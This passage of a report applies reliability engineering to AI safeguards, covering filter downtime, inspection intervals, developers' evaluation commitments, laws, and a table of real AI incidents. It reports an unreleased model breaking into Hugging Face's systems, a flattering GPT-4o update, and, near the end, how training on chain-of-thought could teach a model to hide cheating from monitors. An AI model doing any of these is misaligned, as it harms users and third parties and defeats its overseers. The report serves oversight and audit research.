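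Khlaaf (2023) extends the objection to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Engineers have measured how often hardware parts fail and how long repairs take, but AI systems fail because of their design. In Khlaaf's view, measuring the safety of software through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does not uncover the design problems.

The standards leave some room for another view. IEC 61508 generally treats software faults as systematic but doesn't say how to classify machine-learning failures, according to *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving an AI system part of the budget for random failures because it behaves probabilistically. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue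 Safety* (2022) argues that systematic faults add to a safety function's overall failure rate whether or not the standard sets a target for them. It considers numerical targets reasonable for components that learn from data, because they probably contain remaining faults and engineers can estimate how often those faults will cause a failure.

Zhao explains where the probability comes from. A filter that never changes gives the same answer to the same request every time. But the operator doesn't know which requests it gets wrong, or which requests people will send. Zhao therefore defines the probability of failure on demand as a sum over kinds of demand:

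m = Σ P(x) × O(x).

P(x) is the share of demands of kind x, and O(x) is 1 if the filter fails on that kind and 0 if it doesn't. If the filter can't read one language, and 3 per cent of harmful requests are in that language, m is 3 per cent.

This is a different quantity from U. The filter has missed those requests since its first day, and no repair will restore an ability that it never had. If it also breaks and stays broken for 6 per cent of the time, the share of harmful requests that get through is

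U + (1 − U)m,

or 8.8 per cent. More frequent inspection reduces only U.

The value of m also depends on who uses the system. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87 per cent of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them 59 per cent of the time.

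An operator also cannot infer m or λ from the number of faults that testers find. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten in the same period. Similarly, the hundred weaknesses that a red team reports may account for very little of the risk.

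So one can assign probabilities to software failures, but Khlaaf's other point stands. A downtime formula can help an operator decide when to test, but it won't show which line of the configuration is wrong or which language the filter can't process. Khlaaf recommends starting from the conditions under which a system should operate and the hazards that arise outside them.

### Defects that arrive with releases

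Most new software defects arise when somebody changes something. Suppose the operator releases a new version of the filter on the first of every month, and each release has a 4 per cent chance of introducing a hidden defect. The expected number of defects is 12 × 0.04, or 0.48 a year, close to the 0.5 in the running example. The chance of at least one defect in a year is 38.7 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent from the exponential formula.

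The two models predict nearly the same number of defects but different delays before they are found. All the defects now start on release days. If the operator tests quarterly, just before a release, defects stay hidden for one, two or three months. If the quarterly test comes just after a release, it finds that release's defect at once, and the defects from the two earlier releases have been hidden for two months and one month.

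| Test schedule | Tests a year | U |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, just before a release | 4 | 7.8% |
| Quarterly, by the constant-rate formula | 4 | 5.8% |
| Quarterly, just after a release | 4 | 3.9% |
| One day after each monthly release | 12 | 0.13% |
| One day after each quarterly release of three months' changes | 4 | 0.13% |

The last row assumes that three changes released together carry the same risk as three released separately. Combining changes lets the operator test every release without running more tests, but urgent corrections would have to wait or be released separately. Testing a copy before release would avoid even the one day of exposure, if the copy matches the live system.

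The operator doesn't control every change, however. By Zhao's account, the service under assessment includes the model's weights, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the routing of requests, and a supplier may alter some of these without notice. Attackers can also invent a technique that the filter has never handled, which adds a defect without any change to the software. If such outside defects arise once in ten years, monthly release tests limit the resulting downtime to 0.4 per cent and quarterly ones to 1.2 per cent. If releases were less frequent than quarterly, the operator would also need calendar tests.

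Measurements of the system might also serve as triggers. In Dasari's simulations, retraining on fixed dates mostly did better than waiting for signs of trouble. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found the reverse for models that predict whether borrowers will repay. Using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, they intervened only when the data had shifted far enough, and used measured errors to help decide what to do. Compared with retraining every year, this made performance steadier and cut retraining-related costs by about 73 per cent, but the model became modestly worse at ranking borrowers.

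The trigger levels were chosen using the same nine years on which they were tested, so some of the gain may come from hindsight. The errors were also discovered, as they were in Dasari's simulations, whereas a filter's misses may never be.

### Repairs that leave something wrong

The formulas assume that a repair makes the filter as good as new. Pan and colleagues warn that an update to an AI system can weaken its existing abilities, and that evidence about the old version may no longer apply. If one repair in five leaves the filter broken in some other way, and nobody tests it again until the next quarterly test, the average failed period rises from 47 to 69 days and U rises to 8.7 per cent. A second test on the day of the repair would prevent nearly all of this increase.

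A repaired filter can pass the test and still be defective if the engineers corrected only the examples in the test. Suppose the filter fails on 20 test requests and the engineers train it to block those 20. It now passes, but similar requests still get through, and the test can no longer detect the defect. If one repair in five is of this kind, and only the four-yearly overhaul finds the remaining defect, U rises to about 21 per cent. To catch such repairs, the operator needs test requests that the engineers have never seen.

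### Attackers who find the defect first

Attackers who discover that the filter is broken will exploit it, like the burglar with the dead alarm. If harmful requests become ten times as frequent during an outage, 39 per cent of all harmful requests get through, although the filter is still down 6 per cent of the time. The number getting through rises from 60 a year to 600.

Shorter testing intervals are more valuable if news of the defect spreads gradually. If the number of harmful requests per day grows in proportion to the defect's age, a defect that lasts three times as long lets through nine times as many harmful requests. Testing monthly instead of quarterly then cuts the total to about a ninth, compared with about a third if the number of requests per day is constant.

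Zhao excludes attackers from the probability model because they can choose their requests in response to the defences. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't establish that a system is secure. Showing that it is secure requires adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

For systems that face more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 replaces the probability of failure on demand with the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains. But this measure doesn't solve the problem. For a single component it equals λ, which is about 0.00006 an hour for the filter, whatever the test interval. Leaving out the test interval is reasonable if a failure under constant demand causes an accident almost immediately and everyone notices, but not for a filter whose misses go unnoticed.

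### Abilities that grow between inspections

A dangerous ability may grow steadily as the developer trains new versions, or as users of an unchanged model find better prompts and connect it to more tools. The exponential formula describes this growth poorly because it assumes that defects appear at random, as when a shock breaks a valve.

The margin below the danger level is a better guide to how often to evaluate. A model might score 35 on an evaluation where 50 points marks a dangerous ability. If its scores rise by 20 points a year, it reaches 50 after nine months, and if they rise by 30, after six. A yearly evaluation would therefore leave the ability undiscovered for three to six months. Evaluating every six months would be just frequent enough at the faster pace.

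The interval between tests should then shrink as the model's score gets closer to 50. If the model scores 45 at the half-yearly test, it would reach 50 in two months at the faster pace, so the next test should come by then. The calculation is also correct only if the evaluators measured the model's full ability. If the true score was 40 when they recorded 35, the model would reach 50 after four months at the faster pace instead of six.

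The filter also needs more frequent inspection if the model becomes capable of more harm. If each missed request becomes four times as harmful, the square-root rule halves the best inspection interval, from 52 days to 26, even though the filter breaks no more often.

### A failure rate that nobody has measured

Published AI safety calculations often have to rely on guessed probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the three protective layers of a care robot success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It describes these figures as illustrative and not a basis for certifying a real robot. If the layers failed independently, all three would work 79 per cent of the time. Lowering each guess by 0.05 reduces that to 67 per cent.

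A clean record provides only limited evidence about λ. The chance that a filter develops no defect in T years of work is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 per cent gives λ ≈ 3/T, the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record. After two years of clean quarterly tests, the failure rate could still be 1.5 a year, and U could be 17 per cent. A filter with the assumed rate of 0.5 a year has a 37 per cent chance of the same clean record.

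Meeting the earlier target of 2 per cent downtime with quarterly tests requires a λ of no more than 0.16 a year. Showing that λ is this low, at the same level of confidence, would take 19 years without a defect. Counting releases instead of years doesn't help much. After 24 clean releases, the chance of a defect per release could still be as high as 12 per cent, and showing that it is no higher than 4 per cent would take 74 clean releases. All these figures assume that the tests find every defect.

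Observing a few failures narrows the range of plausible failure rates, but the upper end of that range still matters more than the estimate. In a hypothetical example of Zhao's, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations fail seriously. The estimate from tests is 1.8 per cent, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9 per cent, so the company shouldn't accept the system yet. Testing more conversations would help less if they shared users or documents, because their failures would tend to occur together.

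Better records make it possible to check whether a failure rate is constant, as data on self-driving cars show. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies also reported mileage, so Pan and colleagues could calculate failures per mile. The rate fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI, so a constant λ would have been wrong for both. Waymo had the most events, 224, but after allowing for their uneven spread over time, Pan and colleagues couldn't tell whether its rate had changed.

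Those failures were revealed rather than hidden. If a filter develops one hidden defect every two years, observing 224 of them would take 448 filter-years. Reports of AI incidents rarely record how much the system was in use, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

### How far engineers trust the transfer

Pan and colleagues think that reliability engineers can begin work on AI with existing statistical methods, and that the main obstacle is the lack of field records. Zhao also keeps the traditional concepts but expects the modelling to be much harder, and presents the proposed method as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

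In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed concepts, but not failure rates, from aviation, nuclear and automotive practice. They designed twelve measures, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophic failures, and they didn't study attacks. Their measures describe how an agent behaves when tested, so they are closer to m than to λ.

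Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more doubtful about quantitative methods and expect many of them to struggle with systems as uncertain as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by "safety integrity levels", each with its own limit on failure. Feakins and colleagues note long-standing reservations about these levels but see an AI equivalent as a useful direction for research. Even the lowest level requires an average probability of failure on demand below 10 per cent, and two clean years of quarterly tests were not enough to show that the filter met this limit.

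They also criticise safety cases for frontier AI that concentrate on the moment of deployment, and want the argument to continue until the system is retired. The downtime model supports this view. If the operator tests the filter at deployment and then runs it for two years without another inspection, the filter will be down for 37 per cent of that time on average.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments haven't agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Even with better data, there would be no limit to compare with an unavailability of 6 per cent. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set such limits for AI, rather than the companies that build it.

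### What can be decided without a failure rate

An operator can still compare two arrangements of the same filter, because the failure rate λ largely cancels. Quarterly inspection gives 39 times as much downtime as an alarm with one-day repairs if the filter breaks twice a year, and 45 times as much if it breaks once a decade. The case for testing right after releases and repairs doesn't rely on λ either, since it depends only on when defects start. If a test reliably finds a certain kind of defect, such a defect can stay hidden for at most one test interval, however often it occurs.

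The operator needs the failure rate λ to claim that U is below some limit, or, along with β, to choose between adding a third copy of the filter and adding a different filter. A rough guess at λ is usually good enough for setting the best inspection interval, because the interval depends on λ only through a square root.

An operator who can't measure λ can also reduce the worst case by testing more often. After two clean years, the highest plausible U is 17 per cent with quarterly tests, 6 per cent with monthly tests and 1.4 per cent with weekly ones. The highest plausible failure rate is 1.5 a year in all three cases, but a defect stays hidden for less time when tests are more frequent. This works only for defects that the tests can find.

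## How often AI systems are evaluated and audited

The operator in the running example tests the filter every quarter. Real AI developers usually evaluate a model before they release it, but only some promise to evaluate it again by a set date. Many of these promises are to test what the model can do, not whether its safeguards still work, so a company could keep them without ever retesting a filter.

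### What three developers promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in February 2026 to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The commitment appears in version 3.0 of its safety policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, keeps these reports and includes rules for external review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log.

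A Risk Report can draw on tests from months earlier, so a quarterly report doesn't mean that anyone tests a particular filter that often.

OpenAI ties its evaluations to releases and sets no fixed interval for testing. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. This came after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation due only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening the company's monitoring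 and containment at every stage of training.

Google DeepMind also ties its risk assessments to releases. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions only if they have "meaningful new capabilities" or perform materially better. It stops assessing a model when it retires that model or releases a more capable one.

All three companies can change these promises when they like. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, so an auditor who came once a year might find a different policy each time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought earlier versions bound Anthropic to pause development unilaterally under some conditions. He says Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

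### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories assess a model's risks before release and run lighter evaluations during development, at trigger points they may define by time or by the amount of computing used in training. For their most capable models, they also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

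California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report to the state on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review of the framework. Illinois will require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028.

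| Source | Who inspects | What they inspect | Interval or trigger | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Risks from its models | Report every 3 to 6 months | Company policy |
| OpenAI's framework | Mainly OpenAI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | New or updated deployments | Company policy, being rewritten |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Mainly Google DeepMind | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | First release, then material improvements | Company policy |
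| EU code of practice | The developer, with outside evaluators in some cases | Risks from the most powerful models | Before release; updated report every 6 months for the most capable | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
| California | The developer | Catastrophic risks; its own framework | Each new model; framework yearly | Law |
| New York | The developer | Its own framework | Yearly, from 2027 | Law |
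| Illinois | An independent auditor | Large developers | Yearly, from 2028 | Law |

Company policy and law partly overlap. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer that promises monthly tests therefore risks a fine for missing one, while a developer with no schedule avoids that risk. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has its own compliance framework. A promise that appears only in a company's main safety policy may therefore not be enforceable.

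### How the frameworks score on frequency

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. One criterion was how often the developer commits to repeating its evaluations. For full marks, a framework had to set and justify a frequency based on both time, such as every six months, and growth in the computing power used for training.

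| Developer | Score for evaluation frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Magic | 50% each |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | 0% each |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to do so at least every six months, to account for fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic's top score does not apply to its current policy, which came out after the assessment closed.

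The scores measure written promises, so a score of zero doesn't mean that OpenAI rarely tests its models. Major models come out about every 110 days across the industry, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). A developer that released models at that pace and tested each one would run evaluations more often than every six months. But each test would cover the new model, while older models might stay in service without being tested again. The testing would also stop if the developer stopped releasing models.

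A separate group of criteria, on whether developers keep checking that their safeguards work, is more relevant to a filter. No company scored above 43 per cent on these criteria, and six scored 10 per cent or less. Google DeepMind says it may update its safeguards in response to monitoring after release, but it does not commit to stress-testing them periodically.

### The safety buffer

A model evaluated at intervals can become dangerous between evaluations. Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, evaluators set a lower alert threshold, designed to flag that the model may reach the critical level before the next risk assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer.

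The framework gives no figures for the buffer, but its size follows from a simple sum. Let L be the danger level on some test, g the fastest plausible growth in the score per year, τ the interval between evaluations and m the time needed to prepare safeguards. Let e be the number of points by which the test may understate the model's ability. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

L − g(τ + m) − e.

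In the earlier example, the danger level is 50 points and scores can rise by 30 points a year. If evaluations take place every six months, safeguards take two months to prepare, and a score may understate a model's true level by 5 points, the threshold is 50 − 20 − 5, or 25. A model that scores 24 may have a true level of 29. It could reach 44 by the next evaluation and 49 by the time the safeguards are ready, just below the danger level.

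With yearly evaluations, the threshold would have to be 10. Less frequent evaluations cause more false alarms, because many models that score above 10 will still be far below 50 a year later.

Faster progress uses up the buffer. If scores could rise by 60 points a year, the developer would have to lower the threshold from 25 to 5 or evaluate every two months. Halving the interval to three months would not be enough, because preparing the safeguards would still take two months. Google DeepMind's framework says only that the company "may" use these two remedies if its safety buffer is no longer adequate.

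The calculation also assumes that ability grows gradually. A 30-point jump in score from one model to the next can exceed the buffer, however recently the developer tested the older model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the more limited assumption that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. It sets no limit on how fast ability may grow per month.

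On that assumption, growth in the computing power used for training is a better trigger for evaluation than the date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that this computing power doubles about every six months. A developer that evaluated after each doubling would do so twice a year at that pace, and four times a year if the pace doubled. It would also need evaluations at fixed intervals to catch abilities that grow without further training.

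### Waiting for a noticeable jump

Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment for a later version of a model only when it notices a material improvement. Stelling and colleagues object that by then the improvement may be larger than the safeguards can handle. They would prefer frequent assessments on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

Google DeepMind runs automated benchmarks on coding, reasoning and other general abilities, for example at the end of a training run, and uses the results to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The benchmarks take less work than a full assessment, so this saves effort if dangerous abilities grow along with the general scores.

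If a dangerous ability grows without raising benchmark scores, running the benchmarks more often would not reveal it, because they do not test for it. A full assessment on a fixed date would catch the ability if its tests covered it. A developer could therefore use rising benchmark scores to bring a full assessment forward, but should not let flat scores postpone it indefinitely.

### Matching audits to what they examine

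Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of an AI model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. They expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new ways around its safeguards and developers change it. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and the rules about who may approve a release change least.

They therefore suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and half-yearly or quarterly ones for models and the fastest-changing systems. After an incident or a newly discovered type of attack, auditors could do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Software could check some technical controls continuously.

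In other industries, the usual standard is to audit high-risk areas every year, while low-risk areas may wait two or three years. Gomez and colleagues give an example of how quickly AI risks can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, so an audit plan from that summer would have been out of date by the autumn.

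*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal for outside auditors. It warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of matters such as configuration changes. Each finding would also state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one of them no longer held.

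That last idea would stop companies from citing old audits of systems that have since changed, but only if somebody notices the change. A change log can miss one, as micro1's may have done, so a finding should probably have an expiry date as well.

Neither paper measures how quickly audit findings go out of date, so the proposed intervals are judgements. Their order seems sensible, but people may stop following a governance rule within a month even if its wording stays the same for a year.

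Frequent audits also take up the time of the people being audited. Gomez and colleagues list interviews, document requests, demonstrations of procedures and follow-up on repairs, often over several weeks. This work falls partly on the safety and engineering teams whose controls are being checked, and can lead to what Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue". If staff time doubles the cost of an audit, the best interval between audits under the square-root rule is about 40 per cent longer.

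Long audits also increase downtime. If auditors test the filter every quarter but take six weeks to report a defect, the filter is down for about 11 per cent of the time instead of 6. Telling the operator about a serious defect on the day of the test would avoid the added downtime without any extra audits.

Automated checks put less strain on staff and produce results sooner, but they are expensive to build and need access to large amounts of sensitive data. They can also break without anyone noticing, like the faulty quarterly test described earlier, so someone has to inspect them too.

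### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could also work inside a company permanently instead of visiting at intervals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

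On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor may come only once a year, and so is not necessarily an embedded evaluator.

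Embedded evaluators could shorten the time that defects stay hidden by testing a safeguard on the day it changed, without first negotiating access. Testing it unannounced could also help, because an insider would find it harder to prepare for the inspection. For either to work, the evaluators must be free to choose what to test and when. If they had to wait for the company's approval, they might not be much faster than visiting auditors.

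Outside evaluators would also need to be free to report what they found. In the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, no company committed to letting them write their reports without interference. An evaluator who can report a defect only to the company still shortens the downtime if the company repairs it, but regulators and customers would have no way of knowing whether it had.

### What the intervals imply

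The rules specify intervals but not downtime. We can roughly estimate a safeguard's downtime from these intervals if we assume that it develops defects at the rate assumed for the filter, one every two years, and that a test at the end of each interval finds every defect and nothing else reveals one.

| Interval | Where it appears | Mean hidden time | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 47 days | 6.0% |
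| 110 days | Average gap between major model releases | 56 days | 7.2% |
| 6 months | Updated reports under the EU code | 95 days | 11.5% |
| 1 year | Illinois audits | 198 days | 21% |

With yearly audits, a defect stays hidden for about six months on average. The actual time could be much longer, because updating a report or reviewing governance may not involve testing the safeguard.

Yearly audits work particularly poorly for models that are in service for less than a year. Suppose a developer tests a model's filter at release, replaces the model and filter after six months, and has an audit on the same date each year. If releases fall at random times of the year, half of these models retire without ever being audited. An unaudited model's filter is down for an average of 11.5 per cent of its life, the same share as with a test every six months. The filter has a 22 per cent chance of developing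 a defect that nobody would discover before the model retires or afterwards.

The other half have one audit at some point during their six months, which lowers their average downtime to 7.8 per cent. Across all the models, the yearly audit reduces average downtime only from 11.5 to 9.7 per cent. Testing every model three months after release would reduce it to 6.0 per cent.

Retiring a model limits how long its defects can last, provided the developer also retires its filter. But the developer may well keep the same filter for the next model. If the release test covers only the new model, a defect in the filter can last through several models. The developer should therefore measure time from the filter's last test rather than from the latest release.

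A final test at retirement would show whether the old model's successor was about to inherit a broken filter, though it would come too late to reduce the old model's downtime. It would also add to the records needed to estimate λ, which otherwise leave out any defect still undetected when its model is retired.

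## How long defects in AI systems have stayed hidden

A defect stays hidden for 47 days on average with quarterly inspections, and for 198 days with yearly ones. Those figures come from a formula, but AI developers have published enough dates to compare them with real cases. Of the 12 cases below, three have unknown dates, and the defects in the other nine lasted from three days to more than a year and a half. User complaints exposed the defects in six of the 12 cases, and there is no sign that a scheduled inspection exposed any.

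Few of the 12 defects are broken safety checks in the strict sense. Most are faults in how a company runs, trains or tests its models, but many got past tests the company was already running.

| Defect | What it affected | Began | Ended | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o | ChatGPT's default model | 25 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 (rollback began) | 3 days | User complaints |
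| Misrouted requests | 0.8%, later up to 16%, of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (fix) | 30 days | User complaints |
| Corrupted text | Some answers from three Claude models | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 (fix) | 8 days | User complaints |
| Wrong choice of words | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably other Claude models | 25 or 26 August 2025; masked before then | 4 September 2025 (fix for Haiku 3.5) | About 10 days | User complaints |
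| Small exposure of reasoning to graders | Under 0.01% of training samples for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | By February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Large exposure of reasoning to graders | About 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview; also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Unknown, but before February 2026 | Unknown; disclosed 7 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exposure of reasoning to graders at OpenAI | Several released models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Newly built automatic scan |
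| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 (fix) | 15 days | User complaints |
| Instruction to be brief in Claude Code | Quality of programming | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (fix) | 4 days | User complaints, then extra evaluations |
| Open internet connection in cyber tests | Three outside organisations | April 2026 or earlier | 23 July 2026 (tests stopped) | About 3 months or more | One-off review |
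| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 problems | August 2024 | February 2026 (audit published) | 18 months | One-off audit |
| Errors in FrontierMath | 42% of problems | November 2024 for the oldest | June 2026 (corrected version) | Up to 19 months | Unknown |

The companies usually give the date of the fix instead of the date of discovery, so most of these durations include the repair.

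### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). These servers were configured for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts, and the misrouted requests got worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests.

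On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September but did not finish installing it until 18 September.

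If an average of 8 per cent of requests were misrouted from 29 August to 4 September, those six days account for about 70 per cent of all misrouted requests. Finding the bug in its first three weeks would therefore have prevented most of the harm, as in the earlier example of attackers who gradually learn that a filter is broken.

Throughout this period, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released new software to a small group of users first. The evaluations did not capture the problems that users were reporting. Anthropic explains that the results were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a degraded model could still get a normal score. These evaluations therefore had a low probability of detecting the defects. Anthropic also plans to run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch faults like the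 routing error. This suggests that some of the earlier tests also had a coverage problem, because they did not take the same route as users' requests.

Users started to complain in early August, when less than 1% of requests were being misrouted. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

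By then there were two more bugs. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. The Opus models seem to have recovered sooner. The software developer Willison (2025) mentions an earlier Anthropic notice of 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4 and 4.1, which fits the later account's dates of 25 to 28 August.

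### The workaround that hid a deeper bug

The third bug had been in the software longer. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the calculation on Google's TPU chips, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to steps that ran at different levels of numerical precision and so could give different results for which token was most probable. They corrected this and, on 26 August, removed the workaround.

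The workaround had also hidden another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results in certain configurations. With the workaround gone, these results reached users. Anthropic withdrew the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems with that model too. It then switched to an exact method.

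The approximate method had apparently done no harm for about eight months, and nobody has said how old the bug was. The bug was a latent failure of the kind that aviation regulators try to limit, and a repair made it harmful. While the workaround was in place, Claude's answers were right, so no test of them could have revealed the bug. Finding it would have required testing the approximate method on its own.

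Even after the bug became active, engineers had trouble reproducing it. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when they turned on debugging tools. Relief valves at Savannah River posed a similar difficulty when they came unstuck during their first test.

### Reasoning shown to the graders

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text a chain of thought (CoT) and read it, or have another model read it, for signs of intent to cheat or do harm. Reading it can serve as a safety check only if the model writes such intentions down.

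Reinforcement learning (RL), a common stage of training, could teach a model not to reveal its cheating in its reasoning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model fakes a test result and says so in its reasoning, a grader that sees the reasoning will give it a low score, but one that sees only the result may be fooled. Training with a grader that sees the reasoning may therefore remove the admission and leave the cheating.

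Anthropic's practice was to keep its models' reasoning out of training. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still doing so (Anthropic, 2025). Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the grading code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes covered office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of scientific and technical problems.

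The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published Opus 4.6's system card, a document describing the model and its tests, in February 2026, so the error had gone undisclosed for at least about two months. How long it went unnoticed is unknown. The error also affected 7.8 per cent of the training episodes for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the disclosure.

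This was at least the second such accident at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. A separate error had let graders see the model's reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported that error in the model's system card, and Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its development process at that point. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

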